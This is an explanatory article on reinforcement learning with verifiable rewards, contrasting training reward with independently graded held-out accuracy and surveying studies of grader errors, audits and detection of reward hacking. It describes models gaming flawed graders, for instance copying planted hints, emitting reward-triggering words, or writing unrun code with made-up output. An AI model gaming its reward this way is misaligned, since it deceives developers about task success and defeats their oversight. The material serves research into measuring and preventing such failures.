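# Training reward versus independently graded held-out accuracy in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

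## What do the training reward and independently graded accuracy each measure?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on tasks, chiefly mathematics and programming, where a computer program can check the answer. Developers track a run by its training reward, the average score that the automatic check gives the model's answers. Some also plot the model's accuracy on problems outside the training set, as judged by a separate and usually stricter check. The two measures can diverge. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, with a small fine-tuned language model doing part of the checking. The training reward surged after about 450 iterations, but the scores that GPT-4o gave the model's answers did not rise with it and later fell steeply. Accuracy on benchmark problems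 also dropped.

### How RLVR works

The term "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" (RLVR) comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a published recipe for turning a pretrained language model into an assistant. In the established method at the time, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a second neural network, the reward model, to predict which answers people will prefer. They then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. RLVR keeps the training loop but replaces the reward model with a fixed check of correctness. *Tulu 3* applied RLVR to roughly 30,000 prompts, consisting of school word problems, competition mathematics, and instructions with constraints that a script can test. An answer earned 10 points if it passed the check and none if it failed.

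In a single training step, the system draws a problem from the training set, along with its reference answer or its unit tests, which are short checks that run a program on a given input and compare the output with the expected one. The model writes several responses to the problem, called rollouts, which are sampled at random so that they differ. The training grader, which many papers call the verifier, scores every rollout. For a word problem, it extracts the final number and compares it with the reference answer, and for code, it runs the program on the tests. An update to the model's weights then makes the rewarded rollouts more likely and the unrewarded ones less likely.

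How hard the update pushes depends on the algorithm. A widely used one is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which compares each rollout with the others written for the same problem. If r is the reward of one rollout, its advantage is

A = (r − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

and the update raises the probability of rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers that of rollouts with a negative one. Take a group of eight in which the grader accepts two. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each accepted rollout has an advantage of +1.73 and each rejected one −0.58. If the grader accepts all eight, or none, every advantage is zero and the problem contributes nothing to that step. The *Tulu 3* team used an older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), which needs an extra network to estimate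 how much reward to expect. GRPO uses the group average instead. For the purposes of measurement the choice makes little difference.

The grader's verdict is the only information about the answer in the formula. If one of the two accepted rollouts is wrong, it gets the same +1.73 as the correct one. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of grader errors, states that GRPO amplifies whatever the grader accepts, including wrong answers.

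The training reward therefore estimates the probability that the training grader will accept the current model's answer to a randomly drawn training problem. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) describes it as the average probability that the model *solves* such a problem, which is the same thing only if the grader is always right. The estimate is coarse for any single problem, since eight rollouts can only give a success rate that is a multiple of 1/8, but averaging over many problems smooths it out. Some runs' rewards also need to be converted before they can be compared with an accuracy. *Tulu 3* used a reward of 10 or 0, with a 10-point penalty for a response that reached the length limit before finishing, and other codebases give +1 and −1. Below, "training reward" means the share of rollouts that the training grader accepts, between 0 and 1.

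### Two sets of problems and two graders

Independently graded accuracy usually differs from the training reward in both the problems and the grader. The problems are held out, meaning that developers use them only for measurement, and the grader is independent, meaning that its scores are never used in the reward. Either grader can score either set of problems, so there are four possible measurements.

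| | Training grader | Independent grader |
|---|---|---|
| **Training problems** | Training reward | Regraded training score |
| **Held-out problems** | Held-out score under the training grader | Independently graded held-out accuracy |

The experiment in Zhang (2026), *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, fills three of the four cells. The training problems were 250 short Python exercises from the MBPP benchmark. In one arm, a program earned its reward by passing the exercise's original tests, usually about three. Zhang then ran the rollouts against a larger set of automatically generated tests, about 105 per exercise, to find programs that had earned a reward but failed the larger set. Zhang also used the larger set to grade the trained model on 128 held-out MBPP exercises and on 164 exercises from a different benchmark.

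Write R for the training reward, S for the score that the independent grader gives to the same rollouts, and H for independently graded held-out accuracy. The distance between the two curves is R − H. Adding and subtracting S gives

R − H = (R − S) + (S − H)

The term R − S is the grader gap. R and S are measured on the same problems and rollouts, so only a disagreement between the two graders can produce this gap. The term S − H is the generalisation gap, which compares the same grader's results on different problems. The two terms add up to R − H for any run, whatever the quality of the graders. Their interpretation depends on the independent grader being close to right, because any mistake in S moves points from one term to the other.

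An invented run shows how it works.

| | Early | Late | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training reward (R) | 0.60 | 0.80 | +20 points |
| Regraded training score (S) | 0.58 | 0.72 | +14 points |
| Independently graded held-out accuracy (H) | 0.52 | 0.60 | +8 points |
| Grader gap (R − S) | 2 points | 8 points | +6 points |
| Generalisation gap (S − H) | 6 points | 12 points | +6 points |
| Total gap (R − H) | 8 points | 20 points | +12 points |

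Of the 20-point gain in training reward, 8 points carry over to new problems. Another 6 are real improvements on the training problems that do not carry over, perhaps because the model has memorised some answers. The last 6 come from responses that the training grader passes and the independent grader does not. A larger training set could reduce memorisation but would not correct the grader's mistakes, which require a better grader. With R and H alone, a developer would see the gap grow by 12 points but could not tell which fix to try.

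The grader gap, R − S, is the net effect of two kinds of error by the training grader, which can mark a wrong response as correct (an accepted error) or a correct response as wrong (a false negative). If the independent grader is right, the gap equals the share of rollouts that are accepted errors minus the share that are false negatives. A gap of 2 points could mean 2% accepted errors and no false negatives, or 7% accepted errors and 5% false negatives. The gap is negative when false negatives outnumber accepted errors. Huang and colleagues tested three common rule-based checkers for mathematics and found that they almost never passed a wrong answer but on average marked only 86% of correct answers as correct. A model that solves 60% of its training problems would receive a reward of about 0.52 from such a checker, for a grader gap of roughly −8 points.

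R − H can also be split using the remaining cell of the first table, the held-out score under the training grader. Call this score Q. Then R − H = (R − Q) + (Q − H), and the two parts need not match the earlier ones. Suppose Q is 0.66 late in the invented run. The 20-point gap then splits into 14 points for the change of problems and 6 for the change of grader, compared with 12 and 8 when it is split using S. The 2-point difference means that the training grader is more lenient, relative to the independent one, on the problems the model practised on than on the held-out ones. The split using S is the more useful default because it counts the grader's errors on the rollouts that earned reward and so shaped the model.

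### Why the change in the gap matters more than its level

In the invented run, the curves were already 8 points apart early on. We can conclude very little from that number alone, because held-out problems are often harder or easier than training problems, and that difference in difficulty directly changes the generalisation gap. In results from Huang and colleagues, the best checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training) from one of their sound runs scored 93.3% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and 20.4% on the 2024 problems of AIME, an American competition for strong secondary-school students. With a regraded training score of 72%, the generalisation gap would be −21 points on GSM8K and +52 on AIME.

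Most of that spread existed before any reinforcement learning. The untrained base model scored 88.2% on GSM8K and 0.3% on AIME. Subtracting the gap at the start of the run from the gap later on removes constant differences between the two measurements, including the difference in difficulty. For example, Zhang sampled training rollouts at a temperature of 1.0 and evaluation answers at 0.8 (temperature sets how random the sampling is). This mismatch may shift the level of the gap, but it should not make it grow much as long as both settings stay fixed.

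The same reasoning applies to the grader gap. If the checker starts out rejecting many correct answers, the gap might begin at −8 points and end at zero. The model may have learned to write its answers in the form the checker expects, the checker may have begun to pass wrong answers, or both. A reader who saw only the final value would miss this change and conclude that the two graders agree and nothing is wrong.

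Measuring the change in scores does not remove every effect of difficulty. In Huang's experiments, the base model had only 12 points left to gain on GSM8K and gained 5, while the same training raised its AIME score by 20 points. A held-out set that is far too hard, or on which the model already does well, will make the gap between training reward and held-out accuracy appear to widen even if the model is learning skills that transfer. A cleaner design draws training and held-out problems at random from one pool, so that both sets have similar initial difficulty and room for improvement. Zhang's MBPP exercises come close to this, with a split fixed before the first run.

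Gupta and Joshi distinguish a *plateau*, in which the true score stalls while the training reward keeps rising, from a *divergence*, in which the true score falls while the reward rises. If independently graded held-out accuracy stands in for the true score, the total gap grows exactly as fast as the reward on a plateau and faster than the reward in a divergence. The invented run above fits neither pattern because its held-out accuracy is still rising, though less than half as fast as the reward. Many developers would be content to let it continue.

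### What published plots usually show

Most published plots show two of the four measurements, and what a reader can conclude depends on which two.

Papers usually compare the training reward with a score on a benchmark's test set. *Tulu 3* includes such plots for all three of its task types, and both curves rise in each. For competition mathematics, however, the reward check used the same answer-matching logic as the benchmark's evaluation, so the test score belongs in the lower left cell of the table (new problems, same grader). Plots like these are good evidence that the learning transfers to new problems but poor evidence about the grader, because a flaw in the answer matching would raise both curves.

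A second plot from 2026 looks more alarming but is harder to interpret. In *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026) trained models on tasks with known loopholes and showed training accuracy climbing steeply while test accuracy stagnated or fluctuated. They describe this as reward hacking, in which the model raises its reward by exploiting a flaw instead of doing the intended task. In their mathematics task, they had created the flaw themselves by putting the correct answer in the prompt, disguised as a problem number. A model that copies this hint gives a *correct* final answer, so even a stricter answer checker would pass it. Regrading the training rollouts would therefore show no grader gap, and the whole difference between training and test accuracy would count as a generalisation gap. The grader gap is narrower than reward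 hacking because it includes only cases where the two graders disagree about the response.

Other work keeps the problems fixed and changes only the grader. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), a study of systematic grading errors, defines "verifier reward" as the average reward an imperfect grader assigns, and measures that grader's error rates against a ground-truth grader. Huang and colleagues made the equivalent comparison with a real grader. At each checkpoint, they sampled 1,000 training problems, generated new responses and had GPT-4o score them. They plotted benchmark accuracy in a separate panel, so their figure comes close to a full decomposition, although they did not present it as one. Gupta and Joshi recommend that every training study report a trusted score of this kind beside the training reward.

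### Where the design comes from

Researchers studying learned reward models began plotting a trusted score against the optimised one in its present form before the term RLVR existed. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) wanted to measure how far a language model can optimise against an imperfect reward model before the results get worse by human standards. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and defined its scores as the "gold" reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, trained smaller "proxy" reward models on those labels, optimised a language model against a proxy, and scored the outputs with both. The proxy score kept climbing while the gold score rose, peaked and then declined. For reinforcement learning, the gold score fitted the curve R(d) =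 d(α − β log d), where d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's output distribution has moved from where it began, and α and β are constants fitted to each proxy. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at log d = α/β − 1, so a proxy with a smaller β, which in these experiments meant a larger reward model, allows more optimisation before the gold score declines. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports that later work found the same rise and fall in training methods that use no separate reward model. Gao and colleagues interpreted the distance between proxy and gold scores as the extent to which the language model was exploiting the proxy, and RLVR researchers now interpret the grader gap in the same way. Gao and colleagues also described overfitting as a special case of this problem, in which the proxy is the score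 on a finite set of samples and the real goal includes performance on everything outside it. On that view, the generalisation gap is also a proxy gap, with the training problems as the proxy.

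## Why can the training record not show that wrong answers are being rewarded?

Measuring the grader gap requires a second grader, which takes money and effort, so developers have a reason to ask whether they could do without one. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that the data from a training run, including every rollout, every verdict and every change to the weights, cannot show whether wrong answers are earning reward unless someone adds knowledge of correctness from outside the run.

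### How reward rises while correctness falls

Let p be the probability that the grader accepts a response, which the training reward estimates, and let q be the share of accepted responses that are wrong. If the grader has no false negatives, it accepts every correct response, so the probability of a correct response is p(1 − q). A perfect independent grader would give the same rollouts a score of p(1 − q), so the grader gap is p − p(1 − q) = pq.

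Suppose the share of answers rewarded, p, rises from 0.60 to 0.80, while the share of rewarded answers that are wrong, q, rises from 0.10 to 0.40. Correctness falls from 0.60 × 0.90 = 0.54 to 0.80 × 0.60 = 0.48, and the grader gap (reward minus correctness) grows from 6 points to 32. If q had stayed at 0.10, the reward curve would have been the same, but correctness would have risen to 0.72.

A rising q does not always lower correctness. If q had reached only 0.20 in this example, correctness would have improved to 0.64. Proposition 3.1 gives the exact condition. Writing p′ and q′ for the rates of change, correctness changes at the rate

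(1 − q)p′ − pq′

where (1 − q)p′ is the correctness gained as the grader accepts more responses and pq′ is the correctness lost as wrong answers take up a larger share of them. During a stretch of training, reward rises while correctness falls if and only if pq′ exceeds (1 − q)p′ at some time. In the example, each extra point of reward initially adds 0.9 points of correctness, and q must rise by 1.5 points to cancel that. By the end, a rise of 0.75 points in q is enough.

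The proof uses an idealised form of training called gradient flow, in which the weights move continuously in the direction that raises p fastest. Under gradient flow, p never falls, and it rises whenever correctness is falling. Real training takes finite, noisy steps, so its reward curve sometimes dips.

### Why the share of wrong answers grows

Every accepted response earns the same reward, so it is not obvious why q should move at all. It moves because all responses depend on one set of weights, and an update that makes accepted responses more likely as a group need not help the right and wrong ones equally. Let c, w and r be the directions in weight space that most quickly raise the log-probability of correct responses, accepted errors and rejected responses. Moya and colleagues follow the log-odds z = log(q/(1 − q)), which rise and fall with q, and derive

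z′ = p(1 − p) [(w − c)·(c − r) + q‖w − c‖²]

The term q‖w − c‖² is called *hack bias*, and it is never negative. Accepted errors contribute to the update in proportion to their share of the accepted responses, so the larger their share, the more strongly the update favours them. The other term, (w − c)·(c − r), is called *correctness-to-hack leakage*. It is positive when the change that favours correct responses over rejected ones also favours accepted errors over correct responses. For example, training a model to write programs that run without crashing might raise the probability of real solutions more slowly than that of programs that merely return the expected test outputs. Leakage can also be negative and so counteract hack bias. The share of wrong answers grows exactly when the sum of the two terms is positive.

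The team built an artificial problem with 8 prompts and 48 possible responses to each, small enough to calculate every probability exactly. In the main comparison, p started at 2/3, leakage was −1 and hack bias was 4q, so q would initially grow if it was above 0.25. When q started at 0.1, correctness rose along with reward throughout. When it started at 0.3, correctness rose and later fell, and at 0.5 correctness fell from the beginning. The features of the rejected responses also affected the outcome. With q starting at 0.3, changing only those features so that leakage was +1 made correctness fall after a brief rise, while a leakage of −3 let it rise over the whole range plotted. Two runs can therefore start with the same reward and the same share of wrong answers, yet correctness can rise in one and fall in the other.

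However, a pooled figure like q can rise even if the mix of right and wrong answers among accepted responses stays fixed on every problem, as Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) point out in *Wrong the Same Way*. For example, suppose the grader accepts 90% of responses on one problem, all of them correct, and 20% on another, half of them wrong. The pooled q is about 9%. If training raises acceptance on the second problem to 80% and changes nothing else, q rises to about 24%, although average correctness improves from 50% to 65%. In their experiment, with a tiny model trained on 64 single-digit multiplications, this kind of change in how much each problem contributes to the accepted responses could by itself add 0.057 to q.

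Li and colleagues also narrow down the source of the drift in actual training. A common training objective subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting model. At the exact optimum of that objective, the accepted answers to each problem keep the proportions they had in the starting model, so wrong answers do not become more common relative to right ones. Actual training departs from this because it takes gradient steps on shared weights, so an update on one problem changes the answers to others. When the team gave each problem its own parameters, the growth of an accepted wrong answer no longer depended on how many other problems it was accepted on.

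### A small language model that learned to copy the hint

Moya and colleagues tested the prediction on Qwen2-0.5B, a language model with half a billion parameters. Each prompt gave a rule for replacing the digits 1 and 2 with pairs of digits, and a six-digit string to convert into twelve digits. A response was correct only if all twelve digits were right, but the training grader checked just the last two. Each prompt also contained a hint that ended in the right two digits but began wrongly, so a model that copied the hint earned full reward.

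Before reinforcement learning, the team fine-tuned the model on demonstrations that were 30% correct solutions, 30% copied hints and 40% answers that the grader would reject. They ran GRPO for 20 rounds, with two prompts per round and eight responses to each. On test prompts, averaged over five runs, the share of responses that the grader accepted rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share that were correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. The share of accepted responses that were wrong rose from 56.2% to 97.8%. The changes were in the same direction in all five runs, and a second mixture of demonstrations gave a similar result, with 0.5% of responses correct at the end.

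The experiment made this outcome easy to reach, because the team had taught the model to copy the hint and most accepted answers were already wrong when GRPO began. It is good evidence that GRPO can nearly complete such a shift within 320 rollouts, but it doesn't show how often one starts in ordinary runs. A developer watching only the reward would have seen a nearly perfect run.

### Two worlds with the same record

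Moya and colleagues consider a training record that includes every prompt, sampled response and verdict of the training grader, along with the weights, probabilities, gradients and anything else a developer can compute from them. It leaves out only information about correctness beyond the grader's verdicts.

Suppose a programming problem has three tests, and two programs, A and B, pass all of them. In one case both programs are correct, and in the other B fails on an input that the tests don't cover. If a training run starts in each case from the same weights and with the same random choices, both runs draw the same problem and sample the same program. The same tests return the same verdict, which leads to the same update. Both runs then begin the next step in the same state, so their records remain identical however long training lasts.

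A monitor is any procedure that reads the record and is meant to raise an alarm when wrong answers are earning reward. Its input is the same in both worlds, so its output is too. It therefore either raises a false alarm in the world where B is correct or misses the error in the world where B is wrong. Adding randomness does not help, because a monitor that catches the error 90% of the time also raises a false alarm 90% of the time. This result is Proposition 4.1. Logging more data from the same grader does not help either, because the same argument applies to the additional data.

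The results on identification and control use a pair of worlds in which every accepted response that is right in one is wrong in the other. Both worlds contain accepted errors, so knowing that such errors exist is not enough to identify them from the record. Any accepted response has an error rate of at least one half in one of the two worlds (Proposition 4.2). No adjustment to training based on the record alone is guaranteed to make accepted errors rarer without also making correct responses rarer, because an adjustment that achieves this in one world does the reverse in the other (Proposition 4.3).

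Proposition 4.3 applies to the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, which limits how far the model moves but does not steer it towards correct answers. It also applies to a penalty on steep reward gradients, which the team tried on the artificial problem. Without the gradient penalty, training reduced errors and preserved correct responses at every recorded time under one labelling, but never under its mirror image. With a strong gradient penalty, training did both at less than a quarter of the recorded times under the mirror image, and never under the original labelling.

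*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) makes an earlier version of this argument. It proves that an agent can do nothing reliable about a faulty reward if the fault could take any form. In one of its examples, a robot receives high reward for standing in the shower. The robot might suspect that reward and bake cakes instead, but without further assumptions the reward for cakes could just as well be the faulty one. The paper describes its theorem as unsurprising, and one could say the same of Proposition 4.1, which states that a grader's verdicts contain no information about the grader's own mistakes. The proposition is still useful because it implies that a smooth reward curve, little change from the starting model and stable gradients are no evidence that the grader is sound.

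### What the theorem leaves open

Real graders, including the mathematics checkers that Huang and colleagues tested, do have false negatives. Dropping the assumption that there are none changes the algebra, since total correctness then includes correct responses that the grader rejects. The monitor still cannot detect whether wrong answers are being rewarded, because dropping the assumption only adds possible worlds, and the original indistinguishable pairs are still among them.

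The analysis also assumes that the grader does not change during training. A developer who adds tests halfway through a run could rerun old programs and discover that B fails. The theorem does not apply in that case, but only because the new tests are in effect a second grader, supplying information about correctness that the old tests lacked.

The theorem relies heavily on the assumption that nobody knows anything about correctness beyond the grader's results. The proof allows every labelling that is compatible with the grader, including absurd ones. Under some of these labellings, a program that only prints the three expected test outputs counts as a correct sorting routine. The program's text is in the record, so anyone who reads it and knows what sorting means can reject those labellings. A language model prompted to look for cheating can do the same. Moya and colleagues acknowledge that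 their result rules out a guarantee that holds for every labelling, and that a particular monitor may still succeed on a particular task.

Some detection methods that appear to use only the training record also rely on outside knowledge. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) presents a method that cuts a model's reasoning short at various points and measures how early the partial reasoning is enough to earn the reward. In mathematics tests, it performed over 65% better than a 72-billion-parameter model that read the reasoning. The method relies on the assumption that exploiting a loophole takes less effort than solving the problem. This is often plausible, but the method would miss an accepted error that took as much reasoning as a real solution, and it could flag an honest answer to an easy problem. The gradient-based detector from Wang and colleagues groups responses by their effect on the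 weights, and someone must then inspect examples from each group to decide which group is cheating.

Assumptions about the graders can fill the same role. *FUSE* (2026), a method for combining graders without labelled data, includes a calculation that uses three graders' verdicts to estimate the probability that a response is correct. It relies on the verdicts being independent of one another, given whether the response is correct. Three test suites that all omit the same kind of input would violate this. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) corrects the training updates for a grader that makes random mistakes at given rates. One of its two corrections needs only the false-negative rate, but the verdicts alone are not enough to determine that rate.

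### What an odd reward curve can suggest

A developer who has seen past runs might still learn something from an unusual reward curve. *CUDA-L1* (2025), which trains a model to write faster code for graphics processors, uses a second model to check the code for exploits of the reward system when the reward jumps. The jump only triggers the check, and the second model decides by reading the code.

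That caution is sensible, because real learning can produce the same shape. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a model was trained on families of programming problems that it initially never solved. Training first gave partial credit for each test passed, then switched to rewarding only complete solutions. The model suddenly found the key strategy, and the share of problems it could solve within a set number of attempts rose by nearly 100 percentage points.

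Reward hacking does not always cause a sudden jump in reward. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) followed 15 runs with an exact checker alongside deliberately weakened graders. In the hacked runs, the gap between reward and true score widened steadily from the first steps. The run whose reward stayed at the maximum had a different problem, though its curve might look the most suspicious. Nearly every group of rollouts in that run received identical rewards, so the system skipped almost every step. Response length did not distinguish the hacked runs either. Wang and colleagues also saw the share of hacking responses grow gradually until it dominated. It is therefore worth reading some rollouts when the reward curve is smooth, as well as when it looks odd.

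### Correcting training with audits

The training record lacks information about correctness, so Moya and colleagues add some through audits, each of which reveals whether one accepted response is correct. Their method, *projected audit correction*, audits each accepted response with a fixed probability ρ and counts every error it finds 1/ρ times to account for the unaudited errors. From these errors it estimates the direction in the model's weight space that makes accepted errors more likely. It then removes the part of that direction that would also change the reward and moves the weights in the opposite direction to what remains. To a first approximation, the reward keeps growing at the same rate, so any fall in accepted errors means an equal rise in correct responses.

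Theorem 5.1 gives the conditions under which this works. If the audits cover every accepted error the model produces, and the correction is stronger than the pressure towards errors from the reward, then errors become rarer and correct responses more common. If the correction also remains effective throughout an interval of training, the share of wrong answers obeys

q(t) ≤ e^(−λκt) q(0) + (D/4λκ)(1 − e^(−λκt))

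where λ is the strength of the correction, κ is a lower limit on its effectiveness and D is an upper limit on the pressure towards errors. The initial share of wrong answers fades away exponentially. Continuing pressure can sustain a remainder of up to D/4λκ, which a stronger correction makes smaller.

In the digit-replacement task, GRPO had taken the starting model to 2.2% correctness. The same starting model reached 97.2% when the method audited every accepted response. Auditing one in four gave 95.2% and cut the average number of audits per run from 293 to 72. Without the projection step, the model still reached 98.4% with full auditing, but early progress was slower. After five rounds, correctness on a separate set of prompts was 65.6% without projection and 85.0% with it.

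These audits were always right, because a program could compare all twelve digits with the known answer. If an auditor makes mistakes and its verdicts influence the updates, the model can learn to exploit those mistakes too, and the auditor is no longer an independent grader. A developer who trains on audits therefore needs another check to measure the outcome.

The effect of auditing also depends on which responses are audited and how the results enter the update. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, tested several designs on models of 3 and 4 billion parameters, starting from checkpoints where about a quarter of the rollouts were accepted errors. On LeetCode programming problems, auditing randomly chosen responses and giving each detected error a fixed penalty still left errors at 46% to 56% of rollouts late in training. Auditing the groups with the fewest accepted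 responses first, with the same penalty, drove errors close to zero. Much of the difference comes from how GRPO calculates advantages. If the grader accepts one rollout out of eight, that rollout's advantage is +2.65, compared with +0.58 for each accepted rollout when it accepts six, so an accepted error in a sparse group is reinforced much more strongly. In a second environment, a number puzzle in which the model could rewrite the target, two corrections that used inverse weighting of the kind Moya and colleagues use also suppressed the errors. However, their held-out accuracy ended 6 to 12 points lower than that of the sparse-groups-first design, because dividing by a small audit probability makes individual updates noisy even when they are right on average.

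## Which grader errors pull the two curves apart?

Wrong responses that the grader accepts can come to dominate a training run, but the theory does not predict which graders allow this. Researchers have studied the question by deliberately weakening a grader, training a model against it, and scoring the responses with a grader they trust. In these experiments, the grader's error rate before training predicts the outcome poorly. Whether the model can learn to produce the kind of response that the grader gets wrong matters more.

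### Random errors

Suppose the training grader makes mistakes by chance. It accepts each wrong response with probability a and rejects each correct one with probability b, whatever the response contains. If a share c of the responses is correct, the expected training reward is

(1 − b)c + a(1 − c) = a + (1 − a − b)c

If a grader accepts 10% of wrong responses (a = 0.10) and rejects 5% of correct ones (b = 0.05), a rise in correctness c from 0.40 to 0.60 moves the reward from 0.44 to 0.61. The grader gap, which is reward minus correctness, therefore shrinks from 4 points to 1. In general the gap is a − (a + b)c, which falls as correctness rises. If a run's reward and grader gap grow together, fixed random errors cannot be the explanation. Either the grader has begun to accept a larger share of the wrong responses or it has begun to reject a smaller share of the correct ones.

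The formula comes from *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*. Its factor 1 − a − b also determines how well the model can learn, because GRPO's comparison within each group removes the constant a and leaves the true signal at reduced strength. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) shows that training moves the model towards correct answers if the factor is positive and towards wrong answers if it is negative, while the model drifts if it is zero. A grader that errs 30% of the time in both directions still has a positive factor, 0.40. The sign does not determine how good the final model will be. Gupta and Joshi report that in the code-generation runs from *Rate or Fate?*, with the factor at 0.3, the model scored 14.6 with a grader that made mostly false positives and 16.0 with one that made mostly false negatives, against 20.8 without noise.

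Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) report the most favourable results on random noise in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 MBPP programming exercises. Each time a problem came up in training, there was a set probability that every test result for all 16 rollouts would be inverted. They scored the model on 90 validation problems using uncorrupted tests. The average score late in training was 0.890 without noise, stayed within 1 point of that at inversion rates up to 20%, and was 2 points lower at 30%. The uncertainty is larger than these differences, since the 95% interval at 20% noise runs from 2.9 points worse to 1.8 points better. Peak score fell by about 8 points at 40% noise and by 30 points at 50%.

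Inverting the rewards for a whole group flips the sign of every advantage. At an inversion rate of p, the average advantage is 1 − 2p times its noise-free value, which is 60% of that value at 20% noise and zero at 50%. Noise applied to individual rollouts or tests disrupts the ranking within the group, and it did more damage. At a 10% rate, individual flips lowered the peak score from 0.900 to between 0.85 and 0.87, while group-wide flips left it at about 0.89, though most of those settings had only two runs. The effect of noise also depends on the model. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72% on a mathematics benchmark with the rewards for 40% of questions inverted, compared with 76% without noise, whereas Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% inverted.

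*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards* found that noise hurt performance and that its corrections recovered the loss, though it is sometimes cited as evidence that training tolerates noise. One correction replaces each reward r with (r − a)/(1 − a − b), where a is the grader's false positive rate and b is its false negative rate, so that the average equals the true reward. GRPO's advantage formula would cancel this correction because it removes any constant shift or rescaling. The team therefore also changed how it computed advantages, so part of the recovery may come from that change rather than from knowing the error rates.

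The same team also tested noise that depended on the answer's format. The grader accepted 20% of wrong answers in every format, but rejected 5% of correct answers in some formats and 45% in others. The uncorrected run ended with an average of 17.6% on six mathematics benchmarks, below the untrained model's 20.3%. The sign rule predicts improvement here, because a correct answer was always more likely to be rewarded than a wrong one. The two corrected runs reached 31.2% and 31.9%.

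### Errors that the model can learn to repeat

Plesner and colleagues resampled the noise each time the model saw a problem, so the model could not learn where the grader was weak. Real graders tend to make the same mistake on the same kind of response. When the team replaced the tests with a 4-billion-parameter language model that predicted whether each test would pass, the trained model's validation score peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652 while the judge's reward kept rising. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the validation score peaked at 0.871. The team did one run per judge, and the plotted curves compare the judge's scores on training problems with real test scores on validation problems, so they mix the grader gap with the generalisation gap.

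*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* uses a task that avoids this mixing. The models worked out sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which a program can check exactly. No problem was repeated in training, so the models could not memorise answers, and a widening gap between reward and correctness had to come from the grader. The team trained two models for up to 500 steps with various flaws built into the grader, then used the exact checker to score 16 answers to each of 500 new problems.

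| Flaw in the training grader | Correct answers, Qwen3-1.7B | Correct answers, OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, at the training temperature | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| No flaw | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formula layout | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
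| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Rejecting a particular format did little lasting harm because the models learned to avoid it. Even a grader that rejected every answer in English only delayed learning. Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repeated words that confused the language detector. The grader gap therefore rose from well below zero towards zero without the grader accepting any wrong answers.

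The grader that accepted near misses caused correctness to plateau well below the reward, which stayed at its maximum. By about step 50, the grader was accepting nearly all of the models' wrong answers, so almost every rollout earned full reward and the advantages went to zero.

Rewarding a word also affected the rest of the response. With "Certainly", the model opened with that word and then mostly worked the sum correctly. With "python", it wrote a program, did not run it, and made up the output. Both words earned full reward, but only "Certainly" came with a useful way of working. Such triggers also occur in unmodified graders. Gupta and Joshi cite a run in which a language-model judge favoured phrases that typically open a reasoned answer, and 94% of the trained model's outputs became "Thought Process:".

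To predict which triggers do harm, the team defined a trigger's *conditional advantage* as the average advantage that responses containing it would get from the exact checker. It is positive if those responses are correct more often than others to the same problem. The team trained OLMo about 60 times, each time with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. Four of these phrases illustrate the pattern.

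| Rewarded phrase | Share of initial responses containing it | Conditional advantage | Share correct after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |

Phrases associated with correct work led to a plateau, whether they were common or rare. Phrases associated with poor work led to collapse if they were common at the start, as "reason step by" was, because the model soon learned that they earned reward. "Let me verify" was about as strongly associated with poor work but half as common, and it disappeared as the model learned to solve the problems. That run ended with results close to those of a run with a perfect grader.

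Models can even end up worse when the grader's initial error rate is lower. The team changed the grader that accepted near misses so that it accepted them in only one direction, for example answers that were slightly too high but not slightly too low. This grader accepted strictly fewer wrong answers than the original, yet the trained models did worse, particularly OLMo. The one-sided error seems to have pushed them towards consistent over- or underestimates.

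A less reliable trigger did less damage. When "python" earned its undeserved reward only 80% of the time, training was much slower but did not fully collapse, and at 50% the models did not exploit the flaw. This is probably because solving problems can never earn more than a trigger that always works, but a model that solves over half of its problems earns more than it would from a trigger that works half the time. The outcome also depended on the model, since Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote "python" during training and so trained normally with a grader that ruined the other two models.

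In a further test, the exact checker provided the reward at some of the steps. Using it once every ten steps was enough to repair most of the damage in the runs that had plateaued. The "python" run still collapsed at that rate, and preventing the collapse required the exact checker at every second step. In most cases, the models kept using the trigger but learned to combine it with correct work. The flawed grader then accepted every answer, so only the exact checker's rewards provided a training signal.

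### Padding, starvation and graders that are wrong but harmless

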